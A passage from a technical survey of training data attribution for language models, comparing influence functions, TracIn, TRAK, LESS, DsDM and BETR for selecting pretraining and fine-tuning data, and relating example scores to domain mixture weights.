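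$$s_i \approx \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta)^{\top} (G + \delta I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is what the Hessian would be if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters. The damping term $\delta I$ adds a small positive number $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have 2 million entries in total, while the layer's full block of $G$ has a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects this approximation by measuring the curvature again along its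 main directions. They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

Multiplying the target gradient by the inverse matrix once, before scoring any documents, saves a lot of computation, because each training document then needs only a gradient and a dot product.

### Following the training run

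TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. A gradient step on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell_i$, and this lowers the target loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\nabla\ell_i$. TracIn adds up these amounts over saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, from different points in training:

$$s_i = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_c)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_c).$$

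An example scores highly if training on it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the target would. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, modifies this score by adjusting the training gradients for Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, and by comparing only the directions of the gradients.

TracIn credits an example with its immediate effect and ignores what later training does to that effect. More elaborate methods track it to the end of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse one called SGD-influence. It estimates how much the final target loss would rise if the developer had left example $i$ out of the update at step $t^*$ of a run with $T$ steps:

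$$\eta_{t^*}\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla \ell_i(\theta_{t^*}).$$

The product describes how each later step changes the effect, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each step shrinks the effect in that direction by 1%, and about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps. In flat directions, the effect can last until the end of training.

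This approach, called unrolled differentiation, is closely related to the influence function. Suppose that, in a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the example's accumulated effect by $1 - \eta h$ and adds $\eta g$. The total settles at $g/h$, the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence function. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum, so it may explain why influence functions work as well as they do on neural networks.

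### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel does for examples what RegMix does for domains. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the target loss of each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the loss from which examples were in the subset $S$:

$$L_{\text{target}}(S) \approx b - \sum_{i \in S} s_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the coefficient $s_i$ is the score of example $i$. A datamodel estimates the effect of actually leaving examples out, so it does not rely on a formula for tiny changes in weight. But it takes too many runs to be practical for pretraining. Olmix needed about three proxy runs per domain, and at that rate a datamodel for a million documents would take three million. Assuming that most scores are close to zero reduces the number, but not enough.

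TRAK estimates a datamodel's scores from the gradients of a few trained models. It starts from the log-odds of the correct output, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that output. TRAK takes the gradient of this quantity for each example, compresses it with a random projection, and treats the network as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients. A well-known formula approximates the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. It has the same form as the influence function, but compressing the gradients makes the matrix small enough to invert.

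### Leave-one-out tests and held-out subsets

The direct way to test a score is to retrain the model without the example and see how much the target loss changes. In *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it further on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time and changing nothing else, and measured the loss on 64 other passages. The scores from AdamW-influence, a version of SGD-influence for the AdamW optimizer, had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. MAGIC, which differentiates back through the whole run, reached 0.833.

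These are good results, but the run had only 16 steps of 32 passages each. The team also had to turn off some ordinary sources of numerical noise to measure such small changes in loss.

Another test, the linear datamodeling score, is closer to what a developer does with attribution scores. Researchers train models on new random subsets of the data, predict each model's target loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and check whether the predictions rank the models correctly. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that this still takes hundreds of training runs, so researchers have used it only on fairly small language models.

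### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss stops falling.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on image classifiers. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also depended on the choice of test image and on training settings such as weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues replied that the cause of the fragility was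 still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

A different answer is that the estimates are accurate, but for another question. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) traced most of the disagreement with retraining to the two failed assumptions. It proposed that influence functions describe the solution to the following problem, the proximal Bregman response function:

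$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of the real training run, whether or not it converged. The term $D_j$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $j$ has moved from the trained model's prediction, and the last term penalizes moving the parameters. The problem is to adjust the trained model to fit example $i$ slightly better while changing as little else as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula with $(G + \delta I)^{-1}$ gives the exact influence for this problem.

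That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it is less useful to someone choosing pretraining data, who wants to know what happens when a new model trains on different documents from the start. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the adjusted model, not a retrained one, and did not test how closely the two models match. On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the adjusted model about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

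### Chance differences between training runs

Even retraining does not give a single correct score. The initial parameters and batch order are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and these differences can be much larger than the effect of one document. Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and deleting a document raises the average loss by 0.0001. A researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it to measure that rise with a standard error of half its size.

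Single documents seem to have small effects. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, Grosse and colleagues estimate that adding another copy of even the most influential passage would multiply the probability of the model's whole reply by less than 2.7.

Replaying the same run with the same random choices, as in the GPT-2 test, removes most of the noise. But this measures an example's effect on that one run, and a developer about to train a new model needs the average effect across runs.

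Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce. Which example is most influential then depends on which property of that distribution is measured. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

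This view may also explain some of the fragility results. In a summary of the work, Mlodozeniec and Reid say that influence functions did badly at leave-one-out prediction because earlier researchers used too few training runs, and that they can predict the effect with enough runs. They also report that distributional influence was better at choosing which images to drop from a vision model's training data. If they are right, some of the apparent error was noise in the tests. But a developer who needs many runs to get reliable scores loses much of attribution's advantage over retraining.

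### Optimizers, learning rates and long runs

Methods that follow the training run also have errors, and Deng and colleagues found that the largest avoidable one comes from the optimizer. The standard formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each step. The table shows how well the scores ranked the real effects of leaving out examples, with and without their correction, AdamW-influence.

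| Model and task | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Accounting for AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
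| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but at the higher learning rates the scores were sometimes still nearly useless. The formulas treat each training step's effect on the parameters as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. For examples used near the end of the run, AdamW-influence produced almost perfect rankings within a batch, even at the highest learning rates in the digit experiments.

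Deng and colleagues conclude that selecting data during training, by estimating each example's effect a few steps ahead, is often better than scoring every example against a finished run. On the digit task, the best distance to look ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. They also derived an estimate of the error in each example's score. It needs no retraining and correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could use it to identify scores that are likely to be wrong.

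Pretraining combines fairly high learning rates with hundreds of thousands of steps, so these results suggest that scores would be inaccurate for a document's effect over a whole pretraining run. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had about 1 billion parameters and was tested only in fine-tuning.

### Tests on practical tasks

A score can be a poor estimate of a document's effect and still be useful. DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues for attribution on language models, therefore tests whether scores help with choosing training data, finding a few unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary chats, and finding the training text behind a fact. To test the choice of pretraining data, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model from its 10,000-step or 30,000-step checkpoint for 200 more steps on the documents each method selected, then measured its average accuracy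 on seven tasks. They used the same sampling procedure for every method so that differences in accuracy would come from the scores.

They also included methods that do not estimate a document's effect on training. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the target, giving more weight to rare words. Representation similarity compares the vectors the model computes for each text. The table shows the best result of each kind. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve for unsafe examples and the share of supporting passages among the top 50 results for facts. Both have a maximum of 1.

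| Job | Best attribution method | Best other method | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining data, after 10,000 steps | 47.8 (MATES) | 47.7 (educational-value classifier) | 46.7 |
| Pretraining data, after 30,000 steps | 50.3 (gradient similarity) | 50.6 (educational-value classifier) | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuning data, average of three tests | 61.2 (LESS) | 63.0 (weighted representation similarity) | 61.8 |
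| Unsafe examples | 0.704 (LESS) | 0.989 (representation similarity) | not reported |
| Unsafe examples, with safe lookalikes | 0.515 (LESS) | 0.817 (WildGuard, a safety classifier) | not reported |
| Facts, 1-billion-parameter Pythia model | 0.500 (LESS) | 0.376 (representation similarity) | not reported |
| Facts, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.626 (gradient similarity) | 0.625 (representation similarity) | not reported |

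Attribution was clearly better only at tracing facts in the smaller Pythia model. In pretraining it beat random choice by half a point to a point, but so did an ordinary document filter. In fine-tuning, LESS did slightly worse than random choice on average. Two hundred steps is a short test, and Jiao and colleagues expect that methods that respond to what the model has already learned will gain more over a long run. With badly chosen sampling settings, attribution did worse than random selection.

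The safe lookalikes were refusals of harmful requests, and attribution often mistook them for unsafe examples. This fits the warning in *Under the Influence* about incidental features, which here are probably subject and style. The comparison with WildGuard is somewhat unfair because its developers built it to recognize unsafe chats. But representation similarity also fell, to 0.597 at best.

For the fact test, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting passages with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a method could not succeed by matching words. In the 8-billion-parameter results, the best attribution method only tied with representation similarity, and LESS did worse, at 0.491. These results do not really support the paper's conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods on this test.

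Earlier studies disagreed about whether attribution beats BM25 at tracing facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that those studies used different texts, questions and tasks, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They varied one property of the data at a time.

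When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were unique strings, which made the right documents easy to find.

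Accurate scores would also show some of this decline, because each of 50 interchangeable documents should score close to zero, as in the photosynthesis example. But a document that states the fact should still rank above an unrelated one, and often it didn't.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$,

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

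where $L_{\text{log-odds}}$ is the negative of the log-odds. If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the key word a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that word shrinks to a hundredth of its log-odds value. A word with a probability of 0.5 keeps half. The few words that state the fact therefore add almost nothing to the document's score, and the rest of the document adds noise.

In one test with irrelevant documents, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds gradient raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. The log-odds gradient also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. It increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased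 the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

It is less clear that a developer choosing training data should make the same change. The factor $1 - p$ reflects how little more the model has to learn from a word it already predicts. A researcher has to correct for this to find out where a model learned a fact, but a developer may want to keep it when choosing what the model should train on next. Success at tracing facts is therefore weak evidence that a method will pick good training data.

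## How much does selecting examples by influence improve a model?

The most direct way to test whether influence scores select useful data is to train a model on the selected examples and measure its ability. In the best-known pretraining experiment, selecting examples by influence halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. In fine-tuning, results have ranged from slightly worse than random selection to about three points better, and methods that only compare texts have often done at least as well.

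### DsDM

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, treated the choice of pretraining data as an optimization problem: of all the subsets of a given size, find the one whose trained model has the lowest loss on some target tasks. Their pool was the English part of C4, a public web crawl, cut into about 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. They predicted the loss for a subset with a linear datamodel. Write $s_i(x)$ for the influence score of sequence $i$ on target question $x$. With $n$ target questions, the best subset of size $k$ is then simply the $k$ sequences with the highest average score,

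$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_i(x).$$

Adding up fixed scores makes selection easy but ignores redundancy. The method might take none of the 500 explanations of photosynthesis, even though the model needs one.

Engstrom and colleagues estimated the scores by applying TRAK to four 125-million-parameter models. They first selected data for one task at a time: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Jeopardy (trivia), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and a set of simple algorithmic problems. On each task, a 125-million-parameter model trained on the selected data matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times as much compute.

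The selected text often looked useless. High-scoring sequences for SQuAD included a rambling advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary page full of repeated sentences. Two methods based on text similarity picked clean, encyclopedic prose for the same task, but the resulting models did no better than models trained on random data. Some of the lowest-scoring sequences contained questions and answers, yet models trained on them did much worse than models trained on random text. A person filtering the corpus by reading it would probably have made the wrong choices.

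The 2× compute multiplier comes from a second experiment, meant to improve general ability. Engstrom and colleagues selected training data to improve performance on an equal mix of SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA, trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The largest model trained on selected data averaged 38.3%, compared with 36.3% for a model of the same size trained on random data. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on random data with twice the compute, also averaged 38.3%. The table averages the published accuracies within each group of three benchmarks.

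| Benchmarks | Selected data, 1.3 billion parameters | Random data, 1.3 billion | Random data, 1.8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| World knowledge | 34.3 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| All 15 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

Essentially all of the gain is in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the abilities that SQuAD and Jeopardy test. On the other nine benchmarks taken together, the selected data did very slightly worse than random data at the same model size. The 2× figure is an average over this particular list of benchmarks, so a list with fewer question-answering tasks would have given a lower figure. The choice of target can also do harm, as when Engstrom and colleagues aimed only at LAMBADA and world knowledge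 fell below the level that random data gave.

None of the baselines was a tuned mixture. Besides random data, Engstrom and colleagues compared DsDM with three methods:

- a classifier of the kind used to filter data for GPT-3, trained here to recognize text like Wikipedia, books and web pages that people had shared
- DSIR, which samples documents so that their short word sequences match those of the same sources
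- SemDeDup, which removes documents that are close in meaning to others

At each model size, these methods generally matched random selection or did worse. DsDM clearly beat them, but the experiment did not measure what it would add for a developer who already tunes topic shares or uses one of the stronger filters that came later. The comparison with random data may slightly understate DsDM's benefit, because models trained on the selected data for four epochs (passes over the same text) and on the random data for only one.

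The multiplier also leaves out the compute for scoring. Engstrom and colleagues put that at about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through the small models, which is roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2 × 10²⁰, so selecting the data took over four times as much compute as training on it. The researchers expect the method to be worth the compute for larger models and when a developer reuses the scores. That is reasonable, but it depends on the gain carrying over to models much larger than the ones they trained.

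### Selecting again as the model learns

DsDM chooses all the data before the final run begins, but a document that helps early in training may not help halfway through. MATES, another method for pretraining, divides the run into stages. It measures how training on each document in a sample changes the current model's loss on a target task, fits a small model to predict those effects for the rest of the corpus, and uses the predictions to select data for the next stage. Group-MATES extends this to the joint effect of documents selected together, which a linear datamodel ignores.

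Little independent evidence supports MATES. In the pretraining test by Jiao and colleagues, MATES performed about as well as an ordinary document filter, but the test was too short to show much benefit from repeated selection.

A related method gives some support to the idea that the choice of data should adapt to the model. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to weight the training loss of each sequence in a small batch of eight. Like TracIn, this network favours sequences whose gradients point in the same direction as the target's. Because it processes the whole batch together, it can also take account of what the other sequences contribute.

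Yu and colleagues split a run of 30 billion tokens into five stages and updated the weighting network between them, with LAMBADA as the target. A 370-million-parameter model trained on randomly chosen data with learned weights outperformed models trained on unweighted random data and on data selected by DSIR or by QuRating, a filter that imitates GPT-3.5's judgements of quality. The learned weights also helped a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The corpus, SlimPajama, labels every document's domain, so a tuned mixture would have been a natural baseline, but Yu and colleagues did not include one.

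### LESS and fine-tuning data

LESS selects examples for instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer requests. It first trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool, using small added matrices called LoRA adapters to keep the gradients to a manageable size. It then scores every example by how closely its gradient direction matches those of a few examples from the target task.

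*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful independent test. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (7 billion parameters) separately on each selection, and averaged the results. Their own method, RDS+, computes no gradients. It runs the untuned model over each example, averages the last layer's vectors with more weight on later words, and compares the result with averages computed the same way for the target examples. Both methods cycle through the target examples, selecting the best remaining match for each in turn, so no single target example dominates the selection.

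| How the examples were chosen | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| NV-Embed, a large text-embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, equal amounts from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR, a small text-embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, in proportion to source size | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Examples of middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |

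LESS beat proportional random selection by 3.3 points. A mixture rule that draws equal amounts from each source, without scoring any examples, gained 1.3 of those points. Some of the remaining 2 points come from choosing data separately for each task, which random selection can't do.

RDS+ had a higher average score than LESS, but about four fifths of the gap comes from one coding test, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6, well below random selection. LESS was ahead on grade-school mathematics and on questions in several languages. Each score comes from a single training run, so a difference of about a point on one task is weak evidence that either method is better.

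Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was ahead on the small pool and improved by four points on the large one. They never ran LESS on the large pool, because computing gradients for all 5.8 million examples three times would have taken too much compute. Several other methods got worse with the larger pool, so we can't assume that LESS would have improved. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) cites the study as evidence that comparing a model's internal vectors can outperform influence "at larger scales", which the study doesn't quite show.

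Later work has mostly weakened the case for LESS. In the fine-tuning tests by Jiao and colleagues, for example, it did no better than random selection. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) raised the baseline for gradient methods further, improving on RDS+ by 1.36 and 1.54 points when selecting 70,000 and 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million, again without influence scores.

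One possible reason for the weak results is that LESS is sensitive to how the target examples are worded. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, reworded the instructions in the target examples without changing the content and ran LESS again. Of all the examples that LESS selected under either of two wordings, it selected an average of only 48% under both with LLaMA-2-7B, and 40% with Qwen3-4B-Base. For mathematics problems with the Qwen model, the figure was 13%. A method that responded mainly to what the target examples teach should be less sensitive to rewording, although low overlap doesn't by itself show that the selections are poor, since two different sets of examples could be equally good.

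Gu and colleagues' method, CIGA, combines the gradient from one layer that is fairly insensitive to wording with a comparison of meaning. When selecting 5% of the pool, it beat random selection by 2.11 points with LLaMA and 1.04 with Qwen. LESS scored lower than CIGA on both models, so its gain over random selection must have been smaller. With Qwen, fine-tuning on the whole pool scored 1.12 points lower than fine-tuning on a random 5%, so a selection method could beat the whole pool without choosing examples well.

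### When changing the weight of influential examples fails

An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on abstention, a model's tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one.

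They then took the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, doubled their weight or deleted them, and retrained each model with the examples in the same order. As a control, they did the same to random examples. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, changing the weights had weak and inconsistent effects and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Tests with other weights showed no clear relation between the size of the change and the size of the effect.

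The rankings did contain some information, though. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected instructions but replaced the responses with refusals to answer, the models abstained much more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. Rewriting worked on examples from both ends of the ranking. This suggests that the scores identified examples relevant to abstention but were less reliable about whether each one encouraged or discouraged it. That is a serious weakness for data selection, because a developer needs to know the direction of an example's effect to decide whether to keep it.

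Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reweighting examples selected by influence had little advantage over reweighting random ones. Kachler and colleagues mention one such study by Li and colleagues (2025), who attribute the result partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian.

These failures are consistent with the DsDM result. Deleting 2.5% of a fine-tuning set is a small change, and a few mistaken scores could cancel out the benefit of the accurate ones. DsDM made a far bigger change to the training data, keeping only about 3% of its pool for the largest model. A noisy ranking can still be useful if the developer only needs the top few percent to be better than average, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do with one particular example.

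### Matching documents to a target without influence

DsDM and LESS both know which tasks the developer wants to improve. Random selection doesn't, and neither does a general quality filter, so part of attribution's advantage may come simply from having a target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how far a developer can get with a target alone. It describes benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method developed at Apple that never estimates a document's effect on training:

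1. Take about 10 million documents from the pool and convert them and the benchmark questions into vectors with a text-embedding model.
2. For each benchmark question, rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognize documents in the top 10%, and apply it to the whole pool.

BETR takes its benchmark questions from training sets, not from the test questions used to grade the models. In the main comparison, the Apple team kept the top 10% of the text, trained more than 500 models, and fitted scaling laws to the results. On a pool from DCLM, a public project to compare data filters, BETR's multiplier was 1.8× over DCLM-Baseline, a strong document filter trained to recognize plain-language explanations and instruction data. On a second pool, Nemotron-CC, it was 2.5× over the same type of filter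 and 2.8× over Nemotron's own selection of high-quality text. On both pools, it was 4.7× over unfiltered data.

DsDM's 2× over random data is most comparable to BETR's 4.7× over unfiltered data, but the two papers used different pools and benchmarks. More importantly, the BETR figures are for the ten benchmarks it targeted, while DsDM targeted three tasks and was tested on 15 others. BETR was also tested in the harder case, with 39 other benchmarks as its targets. The table gives average accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the DCLM pool.

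| Data | The ten standard benchmarks | The 39 other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting examples for the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points and lowered the average on the others by 2.1. Selecting for the 39 did about as well as the ordinary filter everywhere. So a large part of the 1.8× comes from specializing in the tasks used for evaluation. The gains in DsDM, which are concentrated in benchmarks that resemble its targets, look like a milder case of the same specialization.

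Engstrom and colleagues have some evidence that the selection method matters as well as the target. They gave DSIR and the classifier the same three target tasks as DsDM, and with models of 760 million parameters neither method beat random data. But both rely on individual words and short phrases, and the BETR experiments show that how documents are matched to the target matters a great deal. In a shorter run, a classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages averaged 59.7 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for BETR and 56.0 for unfiltered data. Averaging a document's similarity over all the questions, instead of using its best match, also lost about four points. Text similarity may therefore work better than the weak baselines in the DsDM experiments suggest. The BETR comparisons included no influence method, so it is still unknown which would do better with the same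 pool and targets.

The BETR scaling experiments also suggest that DsDM's gain may not hold for larger models. The best share of the Nemotron-CC pool to keep rose with training compute, from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³. DsDM selected about 3% of C4, which was close to the best share for a run of its size. A developer with a much larger run would have to accept lower-scoring documents as well, and DsDM's improvement on its target tasks shrank when it selected larger fractions of C4.

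## How are domain weights and example scores related?

DsDM chooses documents and RegMix chooses domain proportions, but both depend on estimates of how the target loss changes with the same example weights. For small changes in these weights, the value of giving a domain more weight is the average of its documents' influence scores. A mixture search therefore estimates averages of the scores that attribution estimates individually. Averaging hides differences between documents in the same domain that attribution could use, but it also removes much of the error in the individual scores.

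### A domain's value is an average

A mixture gives every example in domain $D_k$ the weight $\lambda_i = w_k/|D_k|$. If the developer raises the share $w_k$ slightly, each example in the domain gets an equal part of the increase. Extra weight on example $i$ lowers the target loss at the rate $s_i$, so by the chain rule

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{i \in D_k} s_i = \bar{s}_k.$$

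The shares have to sum to one, so the developer can only raise one share by lowering another. Moving a small share $\delta$ from domain $a$ to domain $b$ changes the target loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx -\delta\,(\bar{s}_b - \bar{s}_a).$$

Suppose code has a mean score of 0.5 and forum posts have a mean score of 0.2. Moving one percentage point of the mixture from forum posts to code lowers the target loss by about 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003. If every score were 10 points higher, the reduction would be the same.

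A developer can get these averages by scoring documents with gradients, or by training small models on different mixtures and measuring how the loss changes. For example, the loss in the data mixing law of Ye and colleagues has slope $(L_i - c_i)\,t_{ij}$ in the share of domain $j$. Differences between the fitted $t$ values are therefore proportional to differences between the domains' mean influence scores, although nobody scored any documents. The formula also implies that the differences in mean influence all shrink by the same factor as the loss falls, so the ranking of the domains never changes, which is a strong assumption.

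### Six documents

Suppose a corpus has six documents of equal length. Those in domain A have influence scores of 5, 1 and 0, and those in domain B have scores of 3, 0 and −3. The developer must choose three, and we assume for now that their effects are additive.

| How the developer chooses | True scores of the chosen documents | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | any three | 1 (expected) |
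| Best mixture (all of A) | 5, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Best documents | 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Best documents, with B's 3 and −3 swapped by mistake | 5, 1, −3 | 1 |

The best mixture captures half of the possible gain over random choice, even though the domain means, 2 and 0, account for only 16% of the variance in the scores. This is possible because the gain from selection grows with the standard deviation of the scores, not their variance, and 16% of the variance corresponds to 40% of the standard deviation. Large differences between documents in the same domain therefore don't show that mixture tuning misses most of the benefit.

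The last row shows what happens if the attribution method confuses the best document in B with the worst. Example selection does no better than random choice. B's estimated mean is still 0, so a developer who averages the same faulty scores by domain chooses all of A and gets 2, as before.

Extending the example to many domains gives a rough break-even point. Suppose the document scores and domain means both follow bell curves, and the developer keeps the same fraction of the corpus under either method. A mixture based on accurate domain means then captures a fraction of the possible gain equal to the square root of the domains' share of the variance. Example selection captures a fraction equal to the correlation between the estimated and true scores. If domains account for 16% of the variance, example selection does better only if that correlation is above 0.4. Deng and colleagues found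 rank correlations from 0.09 to 0.84 even with their correction for the optimizer, depending on the model and the learning rate, so either method could do better.

Averaging scores only reduces errors that are independent across documents. The average of 10,000 such errors is typically a hundredth the size of a single one. But if a method overrates long documents, and one domain consists of long documents, that domain's mean score will be too high however many documents the developer scores.

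The example also shows how a researcher could misjudge how much of attribution's gain comes from its implicit mixture. The best three documents include two from A and one from B. If a researcher kept those shares but drew the documents at random, the average score would be 1.33, lower than from taking all of A. The right share for a domain depends on how well the developer can choose within it, so the implicit mixture can do poorly with random draws even when a tuned mixture would do well.

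### Domain scores from gradients

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2024), in *DOGE*, estimate the domain averages from gradients while training a proxy model. The method, DoGE, applies the reasoning behind TracIn to whole domains. If $L_k$ is the average training loss on domain $k$, a gradient step of size $\rho$ on the mixture changes the target loss by approximately

$$-\rho \sum_{k} w_k\, \nabla L_k(\theta)^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta).$$

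Each dot product measures how well the domain's gradient aligns with the target's. DoGE raises the shares of well-aligned domains as the proxy model trains, much as DoReMi raises the shares of domains with high excess loss. The developer then trains the larger model from scratch on the resulting mixture.

The gradient of a domain's average loss is the average of its documents' gradients. Apart from the step size, a domain's alignment is therefore the mean of its documents' TracIn scores at that point in training. DoGE gets this mean from the gradient of a whole batch instead of computing a gradient for each document, so it needs much less compute than ranking the documents would. *DoGE* (2023), a preprint, reports better language modelling and reasoning on SlimPajama, and similar weights from proxy models of different sizes.

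A later paper, *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (Fan, Grangier and Ablin, 2024), adjusts the domain weights during the final training run, without a proxy. It periodically computes one extra gradient for each domain and one for the target. With 24 domains and an update every 500 steps, this adds 25 gradients per 500 steps, or about 5% more compute.

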